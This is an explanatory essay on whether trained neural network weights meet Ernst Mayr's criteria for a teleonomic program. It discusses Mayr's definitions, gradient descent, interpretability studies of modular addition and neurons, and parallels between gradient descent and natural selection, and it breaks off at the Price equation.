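# Whether gradient-trained neural network weights constitute a teleonomic program

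## What is a teleonomic program, and what are trained weights?

Biologists use the word "teleonomy" for goal-directedness that requires neither a mind nor foresight. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, and a fertilized egg develops into an adult of its species, though neither has a plan in any ordinary sense. In the best-known definition, from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is teleonomic when a stored program directs it toward a goal. The standard example of such a program is the genetic information in an organism's DNA.

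The weights of an artificial neural network are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers start with random values and run a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps to improve performance on a training task. Networks made this way write software, play games and hold long conversations, and much of what they do looks aimed at a result. The weights exist before that behaviour and control it, which makes them a natural candidate for a program in Mayr's sense. Whether they qualify depends on what Mayr required of a program, and he made two statements that are hard to reconcile about one requirement, descent from natural selection.

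### Why biologists wanted the word

A biologist may write that a turtle swims ashore in order to lay her eggs. Read literally, the sentence explains the swim by an event that has not happened yet, and causes do not come after their effects. Many philosophers of science wanted to remove such language and say only that the turtle swam ashore and laid her eggs. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, objected that this leaves out the legitimate question of why turtles do this at all.

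Around 1900, the embryologist Hans Driesch explained the orderly growth of embryos by a guiding factor, "entelechy", and the philosopher Henri Bergson explained the course of evolution by an *élan vital*, or vital impulse. By the late 1950s, almost no professional biologist still believed in such vital forces, but biologists were suspicious of talk of purposes because it still sounded like talk of them. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, describe the new word as a product of this "teleophobia".

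Colin Pittendrigh proposed the term "teleonomic" in 1958, in a book chapter on adaptation. He suggested that biologists use it for end-directed systems, to make clear that recognizing an end does not mean treating it as a cause. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Pittendrigh thought that three developments had made it safe to describe ends again: biologists no longer saw evolution as a perfecting process, they understood natural selection better, and engineers had built machines that seek a target. Pittendrigh believed he had coined the term, but Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937. Allport used it for describing people by what they seem to be trying to do, without positing inner traits that make them do it. He and Pittendrigh had similar aims, since both wanted to describe an end while leaving its explanation for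 later.

Pittendrigh also used "teleonomic" very broadly. He held that anything organized is organized with respect to some end, and Nahas notes that he was willing to count an army or a room as teleonomic. By that standard any working neural network is teleonomic, which leaves little to discuss.

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, complained that Pittendrigh had defined "teleonomic" only by what it was not committed to, so the definition depended entirely on the word "system". He proposed to restrict the term to "systems operating on the basis of a program, a code of information". Earlier writers had conflated the working of a program during one individual's life with the improvement of programs over many generations, and part of Mayr's aim was to separate the two.

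Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass, which set it off that night. The ultimate causes were the lack of insects in a New Hampshire winter and the genetic constitution that the species had acquired over thousands of generations of selection. Mayr placed teleonomy on the proximate side, holding that the bird's flight has a goal and natural selection does not.

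Hennig points out that Mayr's teleonomy no longer separates describing an end from explaining it. The term now covers only cases of end-directedness explained by the execution of a program. So watching a network persistently pursue something does not by itself show that the network is teleonomic in Mayr's sense. An observer also has to identify what inside the network is responsible.

### Mayr's definitions

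By 1974 Mayr had replaced "systems" with processes and behaviours. He kept that wording in 1992, defining a teleonomic process or behaviour as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Bird migration is an example, with arrival at the wintering ground as its end point. The change matters for anything that can sit idle. On Mayr's view, a torpedo running toward a ship behaves teleonomically, but a torpedo in storage is not directed at anything. Likewise, a file of weights on a disk would not be directed at anything, and only the process of a computer running it could be teleonomic.

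Mayr contrasted teleonomic processes with *teleomatic* ones, which reach an end state through natural law alone and, in his terms, have no goal. For example, a red-hot piece of iron cools until it is as warm as its surroundings.

The philosophers Eve-Marie Engels and Ernest Nagel both doubted this distinction. Engels argued that if a program is whatever makes an outcome predictable, then a dropped stone is programmed to fall. Mayr answered that predictability was never the criterion. By Engels's reasoning, he said, a stone that falls in the mountains and kills someone was programmed to kill. He added that any chunk of uranium decays by the same law as any other, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. The stone example is more of a jibe than an argument, but the uranium point has some force. It distinguishes properties shared by every sample of a substance from an arrangement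 that one object has and another made of the same material may lack.

As for the program itself, Mayr defined it as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. He took the word from computing and meant it seriously, claiming a strict equivalence between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists. Already in 1961 he had written that an animal acting on its genetic code is no more and no less purposive than a suitably programmed computer. (He later changed his mind about whether human artefacts are truly teleonomic.)

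Mayr also distinguished programs from feedback. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system measures its distance from a target and corrects for it. Mayr acknowledged a great debt to their article, although the notion of a program does not occur in it, as Vitale (2021) observes in *The Teleological Program*. Mayr considered feedback secondary because it makes the approach to a goal more precise, but something else has to start the behaviour and set the goal. A thermostat, for example, holds a house at a temperature that a person has chosen. Nagel's rival account treated this kind of correction as central.

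Later writers have questioned Mayr's appeal to a genetic program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, lists it among the questionable parts of Mayr's analysis, and Dresow and Love doubt that it can distinguish goal-directed processes from others. Nahas, following the historian Evelyn Fox Keller, adds that genes are both the controllers and the things controlled in this account. Most of these objections concern whether DNA works anything like a computer program, so they count against Mayr's account of organisms but not, without further argument, against applying his criterion to something that runs on a computer.

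### Closed, open and somatic programs

Mayr distinguished kinds of program by where the instructions are and when they get there. In a *closed* program, the DNA holds the complete instructions from the start. He thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects and lower invertebrates is controlled by closed programs, and he also gave an example from birds. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow or a warbler. Once independent, it seeks the company of other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one.

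An *open* program leaves room for information that the individual picks up during its lifetime, through learning, conditioning or other experience. A newly hatched gosling, for example, follows the first moving object it meets and treats it as its parent. The tendency to follow is part of the program, but the gosling learns from experience which object to follow. Mayr stressed in 1961 that the program also limits what an animal can learn, at what stage of life, and how long it retains the memory.

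*Somatic* programs are in the body rather than the genome. When a turkey gobbler displays to a hen, a program in its central nervous system directly controls the movements, not the DNA in its cells. Genetic instructions directed the program's construction during development, but according to Mayr it is "now an independent somatic program". He extended the idea to embryos, where each stage acts as a kind of somatic program for the next.

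The turkey is probably the closest example in Mayr's writings to a trained network. It shows that he did not require a program to consist of DNA, or of any other molecule that organisms copy and inherit. He accepted a pattern of connections in nervous tissue, even if another process had built it, provided that it now controls the behaviour by itself. The example does not settle whether the builder could be something other than a genetic program with its own history of selection.

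### Four tests

Four requirements can be drawn from these texts.

- The storage test: the program is something material, and it exists before the process that it controls.
- The instruction test: it consists of instructions and does not merely describe a state of affairs.
- The end-point test: it contains the end point toward which the process runs.
- The shaping test: the value of reaching that end point has shaped the program.

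Mayr answers the puzzle about the turtle with the storage test. The turtle has not yet laid her eggs when she comes ashore, but the program that sends her there is already in her body, so the cause comes before the effect as usual. He could therefore insist that teleonomy does not conflict with ordinary causation.

The instruction test is based on Mayr's remark that a program is "not a description of a given situation but a set of instructions". A photograph of a finished house, for example, contains a lot of information about the house, but a machine could not build the house from it. Mayr required both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. He did not say how to tell an instruction from a description when the information is in a form that no one can read, which is roughly the case with trained weights.

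The end-point test comes from Mayr's statement that the program must "foresee" the end of the process. He meant that the goal is coded in the program. He did not mean psychological foresight, so he avoided words like "purpose" and "intention". The end point can be a bodily structure, a physiological function, a geographical position, or the act that completes a sequence of behaviour. Mayr could do little to check this demanding condition. He conceded that too little was known about the molecular basis of such programs to say much more than that they are innate or partly innate, and that biologists infer a program's existence from the behaviour of its bearer. No one had found a warbler's wintering ground encoded in its genome, for example. Demanding to see the coded end point in a network's weights therefore requires more evidence than Mayr had for his own central cases.

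The shaping test comes from a single sentence in which Mayr wrote in 1992 that "each particular program is the result of natural selection", and that selection keeps adjusting the program according to how much reaching the end point helps the organism survive and reproduce. Mayr makes two claims here. The first is that natural selection produces the program, and the second is that the consequences of reaching the end point feed back into what the program becomes. The shaping test as worded above keeps the second claim and leaves open whether anything besides natural selection could satisfy it.

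### Does it matter where a program came from?

Two pages after that sentence, Mayr wrote, "The origin of a program is quite irrelevant for its definition." He added that a program can be the product of evolution or the acquired information of an open program.

Mayr had already expressed both thoughts before 1992, in his 1974 essay. Nahas quotes him there calling a program's origin "an entirely independent matter" and warning against mixing present functioning and history in one explanation. Yet according to MacNeill's (2006) summary in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, Mayr also concluded in that essay that programs are in part or entirely the product of natural selection. In the version Mayr revised for a book in 1988, the two statements are in neighbouring paragraphs.

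The 1988 version is the most explicit because Mayr was answering the philosopher David Hull, who had called his definition of teleonomic a historical one. Mayr rejected that label in a passage transcribed in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993). He argued that to classify a process as teleonomic, it is enough to know that a program exists and causes the goal-directedness. He wrote that it is "quite immaterial" to the classification whether the program arose through slow selection, individual learning, or a lucky "macromutation", the single large genetic jump that the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt had thought possible.

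There are two ways to read Mayr's definition. Okasha reads it as requiring an end point and an *evolved* program. If "evolved" is part of the definition, selection is a condition, so all four tests apply and weights fail unless gradient descent is selection or close enough to it. On the other reading, the definition covers only what a program is and does, and the sentence about natural selection is a generalization about the programs that biologists happen to find in organisms. Selection is then not a condition, and passing the first three tests is sufficient.

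Mayr's explicit statements favour the second reading. He was prepared to call behaviour teleonomic even in the first animal to carry a program produced by a macromutation, although that program would have no history of selection. The second reading also fits his view that teleonomy should concern only proximate causes, since a definition that mentioned selection would include an ultimate cause.

Mayr excluded history from his definition, but his handling of reflexes seems to depend on whether they are adaptive. When critics objected that his account would make reflexes teleonomic, he replied in 1992, "Why not?" He held that the eyelid is programmed to close when something threatens the eye, whereas the knee jerk seems to be merely an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as irrelevant as the sound of the heart is to its working. Both reflexes depend on existing wiring and run reliably to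 a finish. Mayr's discussion distinguishes them only in that the eyelid reflex is adaptive and the knee jerk apparently is not, and he hoped that a neurophysiologist would examine the better-known reflexes for adaptive significance. Nahas raises a related, more general worry that the genetic program seems to have as its goal whatever evolution "designed" it to direct, which would bring history back into the definition.

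Mayr seems to rely on selection to identify which of a mechanism's many regular effects is its end point, even where selection is not part of his definition. His words are better read as giving an origin-neutral definition, but anyone who adopts it needs another way to identify the end point, and for a trained network the obvious place to look is the training. The shaping test therefore still matters on this lenient reading, as evidence of what the weights are a program for, while on the strict reading it decides whether they are a program at all.

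### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit multiplies each of several inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Engineers arrange these units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A large language model has many billions of weights. It takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. With different weights, the same arrangement of units computes something quite different.

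Training needs a measure of failure, the *loss*: a number that is high when the network does badly on its task and low when it does well. It also needs the *gradient*, which is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed the same. An algorithm known as backpropagation computes all the slopes together, working backward from the output. The update rule is then

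new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, and training should decrease it. The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size.

A network with a single weight shows how the rule works. Its output is the weight times the input, its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The slope is twice the error times the input, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has fallen to 5.76. One more step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. With further steps, the weight approaches 3, where the output is correct. The procedure uses only the example and the slope at the current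 weight, and the number 3 appears nowhere in it.

Real training differs mainly in scale. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole collection, and engineers usually use versions of the rule that adapt the step size for each weight. Every update slightly changes the same set of weights.

The first and longest stage of training a language model is *pretraining*. The network receives a stretch of text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Over a very large number of predictions, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else that helps to predict text. Developers commonly then train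 the network more briefly on examples of the responses they want, using the same kind of loss.

In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces its own output, such as a computer program, and some procedure gives it a score, called the reward, perhaps by running the program against a set of checks. There is no correct next word to compare with, so the update raises the probability of outputs that scored better than a reference level and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. In one simple version, the loss for each output is the negative logarithm of its probability, multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeded the reference level. With that loss, the update rule is the same as before. At this stage, the weights are usually said to define a *policy*, a rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation.

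The shaping test applies differently to the two stages. In pretraining, the correction depends on how well the network predicted text that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it depends on what the network's own output achieved. The latter at least resembles Mayr's phrase about the value of the achieved end point.

When training is over, the developers save the weights to a file. To run the model, a computer loads this file along with ordinary software that specifies how to combine the numbers, then does the calculation on a user's input. A language model adds each piece of text it produces to its input and calculates again. The weights normally don't change while the model runs. Thousands of copies can run at once from identical files, each on a different task. A copy does not need the loss function, the reward procedure or the training text to run.

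Training a network, which produces the weights, is a separate process from running it, which uses them. Mayr made a similar distinction for organisms. He denied that evolution is goal-directed, because selection depends on past success, not on a future goal, but he held that a bird produced by evolution is goal-directed when it flies south. In a neural network, the candidate for a teleonomic process is running the network, with the file of frozen weights as the candidate for its program.

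## Do weights count as a stored program?

Trained weights pass the storage test. While a model runs, its weights are held as electric charge in memory chips, and they were there before the user typed anything. But the test is easy to pass. A photograph on a disk is also material and exists before anyone opens it. Mayr also required a program to contain instructions, and a weights file contains only numbers.

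### What a weights file leaves out

Most of the relevant evidence concerns *transformers*, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the input, for example from an earlier word to a later one, and an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, write the last part of one small transformer's calculation as

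scores = W_U (W_out ReLU(W_in x) + x)

Here x is the list of numbers that comes out of the attention layer, each W is a grid of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is one score for each possible answer. The weights file holds only the three grids. The order of the multiplications, the ReLU, and the addition of x are in separate code, and the file does nothing without that code.

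Weights depend on the code that runs them, but ordinary software has the same kind of dependence, since a program compiled for one kind of processor is useless on another. The dependence therefore doesn't show that the code contains the instructions and the weights are merely data. The code that runs a transformer is also very general. The same code can run a network that sorts lists and one that adds numbers, in which case the difference between what they do has to come from their weights.

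Like weights, DNA does nothing without something to read it. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe it as an extraordinarily inert molecule, which is why it stores information so well. They say a DNA sequence directly encodes only how strongly different molecules will bind to one another. Proteins already present in the egg do the first decoding. The embryo then makes new proteins and new types of cell, which read other parts of the same DNA. A computer running a network builds no new readers, so weights depend on a simpler reader than DNA does.

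Mayr never treated DNA's dependence on the cell as a reason not to call it a program, although some theorists do. Developmental systems theory treats the genome as one of several resources that an organism inherits, along with the cell and its environment, and gives none of them a privileged role. The same could be said of weights and code. For networks, however, it is easy to test what the weights contribute by keeping the code fixed, swapping one weights file for another, and seeing whether a different skill appears.

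### A written program turned into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates human-written programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Operations that change each item in a sequence separately become MLP layers, and operations that select certain positions and average their values become attention layers.

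Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation could produce. It translates each operation into a small network block and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. It joins the blocks into one model, in which every intermediate result has its own reserved space, and finally converts the model into weight matrices.

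One example program computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention layer averages the marks up to that position. For the string "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and an attention layer then moves the number there.

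If the source code of these programs consists of instructions, the compiled weights seem to as well. An ordinary compiler also produces something that few people can read, so nothing about the format prevents weights from being instructions. But in this case people supplied the instructions, and Lindner and colleagues say only that training could in principle arrive at such weights.

### An algorithm that came from training

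Networks that learn modular addition provide better evidence about training. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 is 13 (126 minus 113). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the network was trained only on examples like this one and was never given the rule.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right. They then worked out from its weights how it did so. The network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation:

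1. The first grid of weights places each input on a circle. For the inputs a and b, it gives cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
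3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.
4. The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

At frequency 14, for instance, the number 55 is at about 293 degrees and 71 is at about 287. These add up to about 580 degrees, which is one full turn plus 220 degrees, the angle for 13. Subtracting 113 needs no separate step, because a full turn returns to the same point.

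One frequency would not separate the candidates well. At frequency 14, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies counted equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

An observer can often describe a system by an algorithm it does not use, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its performance much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it, cutting the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the activity of the MLP layer that correspond to the sines and cosines of the sum. Deleting only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

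This network's training history also helps illustrate Mayr's contrast between instructions and descriptions. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the training pairs and failed on the rest, so its weights then amounted to a record of given facts. The circular algorithm formed gradually after that, and by about pass 14,000 training had removed most of the memorized material. The final weights give correct answers for thousands of pairs not used in training, which a record could not do, so they are a procedure even if nothing in them is a goal.

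The contrast is not perfectly sharp, since Tracr builds some steps of its programs as lookup tables. It also depends on training, because the networks made the late switch from memorizing to the general solution only with weight decay (a pressure toward small weights) or a similar constraint. So a network trained by gradient descent may perform perfectly on its training examples and still have learned only a lookup table, not a procedure.

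Other researchers have since found more than one solution to the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "Clock" and found that some transformers use a different method, the "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the variants. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the periodic features in image generators that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

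Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) later extended the circular account to multiplication using discrete logarithms, which represent each number by an exponent so that multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Weights can therefore appear disordered when researchers analyze them in the wrong representation.

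All of these networks are small and do one narrow task. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still named this kind of experiment as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism as it forms. These experiments show that training can write a procedure into weights, but how much of a large language model is like that remains open.

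### One weight, many behaviours

In a large language model, one weight usually contributes to many behaviours, and no weight has to encode a rule by itself. Even in the modular addition network, the cosine wave appears only across the weights for all 113 inputs, not in any single weight. Such an encoding is *distributed*, meaning that each item of information is spread over many weights, which also help to encode other items.

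A network can even represent more concepts than it has neurons (its individual units). For example, two neurons could represent concept A by the activity (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. The first neuron takes part in representing all three concepts, and its activity alone does not distinguish B from C. But a later neuron can detect A by multiplying the first neuron's activity by 1 and ignoring the second. A gives 1, while B and C give −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together.

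For years most interpretability researchers thought that real networks were full of such packing, which they call *superposition*. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* says that each neuron in an ordinary network is connected to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to do many distinct things. When OpenAI trained networks with only a few dozen connections per neuron, it found small, understandable circuits that were sufficient for simple behaviours.

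Tangled weights could still be instructions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of research by comparing it to turning compiled binaries back into readable source code. A binary is a program even if nobody has decompiled it. The more serious worry is that the network's behaviour may not divide into steps at all, in which case there would be no source code to recover.

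The evidence on that question changed in late 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's running calculation, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. The neuron's incoming weights therefore set a condition and its outgoing weights set an action, which is the form of a simple instruction. The answer depends on whether these conditions and actions make sense or are arbitrary mixtures.

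*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that individual neurons mostly make sense. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view that many neurons mix unrelated jobs. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of cases have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise because a neuron's original job expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

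Cammarata's colleagues took more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A model given a description could distinguish passages where that neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Some individual neurons, however, had multiple unrelated roles.

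Two other groups reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the artificial features researchers had been extracting to replace them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

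Facts are still distributed across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that large models also need many neurons at each step. Keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% took about 14,000 neurons per piece of text in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Testingthewaters asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and other unusual text.

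These findings make it more plausible that a large model's weights are a very long list of instructions, most of which make sense individually. They don't reveal the program as a whole. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team's priorities have moved substantially toward nearer-term safety work.

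### The genome is distributed too

Distributed encoding does not distinguish weights from Mayr's programs if, as Mitchell and Cheney argue, genomes also encode traits in a distributed way. In their view, the word "program" wrongly suggests explicit instructions, arranged logically and executed in sequence, with parts of the genome matching steps in development. Biologists instead find that most traits depend on many genetic variants, most variants affect several traits, and a variant's effect often depends on which others are present.

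They compare the genome with part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples and produce new ones. The network's encoder compresses an image, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers called latent variables. Its decoder expands such a list into an image. The latent variables need not correspond one by one to features such as legs or ears. In this analogy, evolution does the encoding, the genome holds the latent variables, and the cells of the embryo act as the decoder.

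Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to an autoencoder's latent variables, which pass between the encoder and decoder. The weights belong to the encoder and decoder, so this comparison doesn't directly match genomes to weights. But they also describe the genome as a network, with genes as nodes and the strengths of molecular binding as weights. In both comparisons, the genome shapes the organism through the joint effect of many small influences, and no separate part of it specifies each step.

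If DNA's encoding is also distributed, someone who rejects weights for that reason has to reject DNA as well. One could conclude that neither is a program, but that would leave Mayr's definition without its main example. The other choice is to keep his looser wording, "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process, and not require a numbered list of commands. Distributed encoding would then be no reason to exclude weights.

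### Is the shape of a bowl a program?

Loosening the notion of a program risks including objects such as a steel bowl. The bowl is material, it exists before anyone drops a marble into it, and its shape determines where the marble comes to rest. If those properties are enough to make something a program, then weights are a program only in a trivial sense.

In his reply to Engels and Nagel, Mayr contrasted a program with the properties that all uranium shares. He also wrote that the inherent properties of a single large molecule do not by themselves make a program, which requires a combination of molecules and other components.

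Mayr's test distinguishes weights from uranium. Two identical memory chips can hold different weights, so the weights are not a property of the silicon. Networks with the same skill can also have different weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that the random starting values determine which frequencies a network adopts. But a steel bowl's shape isn't a property of steel either, since one bowl may be deepest at the centre and another near the rim. The bowl's maker also fixed its shape in advance, so Mayr's test groups the bowl with the weights.

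Mayr's original proposal allowed the word "teleonomic" to cover loaded dice, which are weighted to produce a desired result. By 1992 he considered human artefacts "only analogs" and wrote that truly teleonomic activities depend on possessing a program. This requirement excludes loaded dice only if the lead inside them is not a program, which is the question at issue.

A process as simple as rolling downhill can also count as teleonomic. In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. He drew pegs and ropes beneath the surface, representing genes, which pull the landscape into shape. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that this picture may be formally correct. If so, the development of an egg, one of Mayr's central cases, is much like a ball rolling downhill.

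Waddington's picture suggests one way to draw the line. Its genes are separate from the surface they shape, whereas a bowl has no separate code. A file that directs a machine to press bowls would be a program, and the bowl would be its product. This criterion fits DNA and weights files, since both need a reader. But it would also exclude the turkey's display. Mayr called the connections in the bird's nervous system a program, yet they act directly, without anything to decode them.

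Mayr asked his critics a more useful question: could anyone explain a computer strictly by natural laws, without referring to information or instructions? Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl explain where the marble stops, and talk of instructions would add nothing. A complete list of the modular addition network's multiplications would also predict every output, but it would not explain why the network is right on pairs that were never in its training data. The circular algorithm explains this, and it has separate steps that researchers can find and disrupt, whereas the bowl has no such steps and gives the same result wherever the marble starts.

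The difference is therefore one of degree. A machine that adds numbers by sending marbles through gates has conditions and steps, so it seems reasonable to call the arrangement of its gates a program. The modular addition weights qualify on the same grounds, as do the weights that Tracr compiles. For large language models, researchers have good evidence about individual neurons and some small circuits but not about most whole behaviours, so the case that these models' weights are instructions is strong but incomplete.

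## Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

On the strict reading of Mayr's definition, whether trained weights are a program depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. Both build complicated things in many small steps, and in both the next step depends on how well the current version does. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether these similarities are enough to make gradient descent a kind of selection.

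### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave probably the best-known conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes all three, which are roughly as follows.

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
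- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

If long-beaked finches raise more young than short-beaked ones, and young finches tend to have beaks like their parents', long beaks become more common even though no individual finch's beak has changed.

A single network under gradient descent does not meet the first condition, because at any moment there is only one set of weights, with no other to differ from. It does not meet the second either, since the weights do not reproduce and no competing set dies out. Strictly speaking, heredity is missing too, as there are no parents or offspring. But each update changes the weights only slightly, so the new network performs much like the old one and improvements can accumulate, as they do through heredity.

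Besides lacking a population, gradient descent differs from natural selection in how changes arise. Mutation is blind, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Finches do not get more mutations for strong beaks because their seeds are harder, and selection can only sort the mutations that happen to arise. In gradient descent, backpropagation uses the error to calculate which way to change each weight, so each change is directed at reducing the error from the start.

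### One weight, two methods

A small calculation shows how much these differences affect the outcome. If a network has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3. At a starting value of w = 0, the slope is 2(0 − 3) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6.

Now replace this network with a large population of networks, each with its own value of w. The values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.1, so about two thirds of them lie between −0.32 and 0.32. Nobody calculates a slope. Each network leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness, exp(−(w − 3)²), and the offspring inherit w unchanged. A network at 0.5 leaves about 16 times as many offspring as a network at 0, but there are fewer networks at 0.5 to begin with. Multiplying the bell curve by the fitness gives a new bell curve, and its mean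 is an average of 0 and 3, with weightings of 10 (one divided by the variance) and 2 (from the fitness function):

new mean = (10 × 0 + 2 × 3) / (10 + 2) = 0.5

So selection moves the mean by 0.5, and gradient descent moves the single weight by 0.6. In general, selection on a population with variance V moves the mean by 6V/(1 + 2V), while gradient descent with learning rate r moves the weight by 6r. If V and r are both 0.01, the moves are 0.059 and 0.060. The match gets closer as V and r get smaller.

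For a narrow population, then, selection among blind variants moves the average in the same direction as gradient descent, with the variance acting as the learning rate. The agreement depends partly on choosing a fitness function whose logarithm is the negative of the loss. With a fitness of exp(−2(w − 3)²), the population would move about twice as far as the single weight.

The calculation compares only the averages. In the population, no network changed its weight, and the mean rose because networks with low values left fewer descendants. Gradient descent changed the weight of the one network it had. Selection also reduces the variance it depends on, here from 0.1 to 0.083 after one generation, so the next move will be smaller unless mutation restores the variance, while the learning rate stays where the engineer sets it. In a network with many weights, a population can move only in directions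 in which its members already differ, whereas gradient descent can change any weight whose slope is not zero.

### Frank's common equation

The agreement in the one-weight example is an instance of something more general. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide any change in a population's average into two parts:

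change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change in trait)

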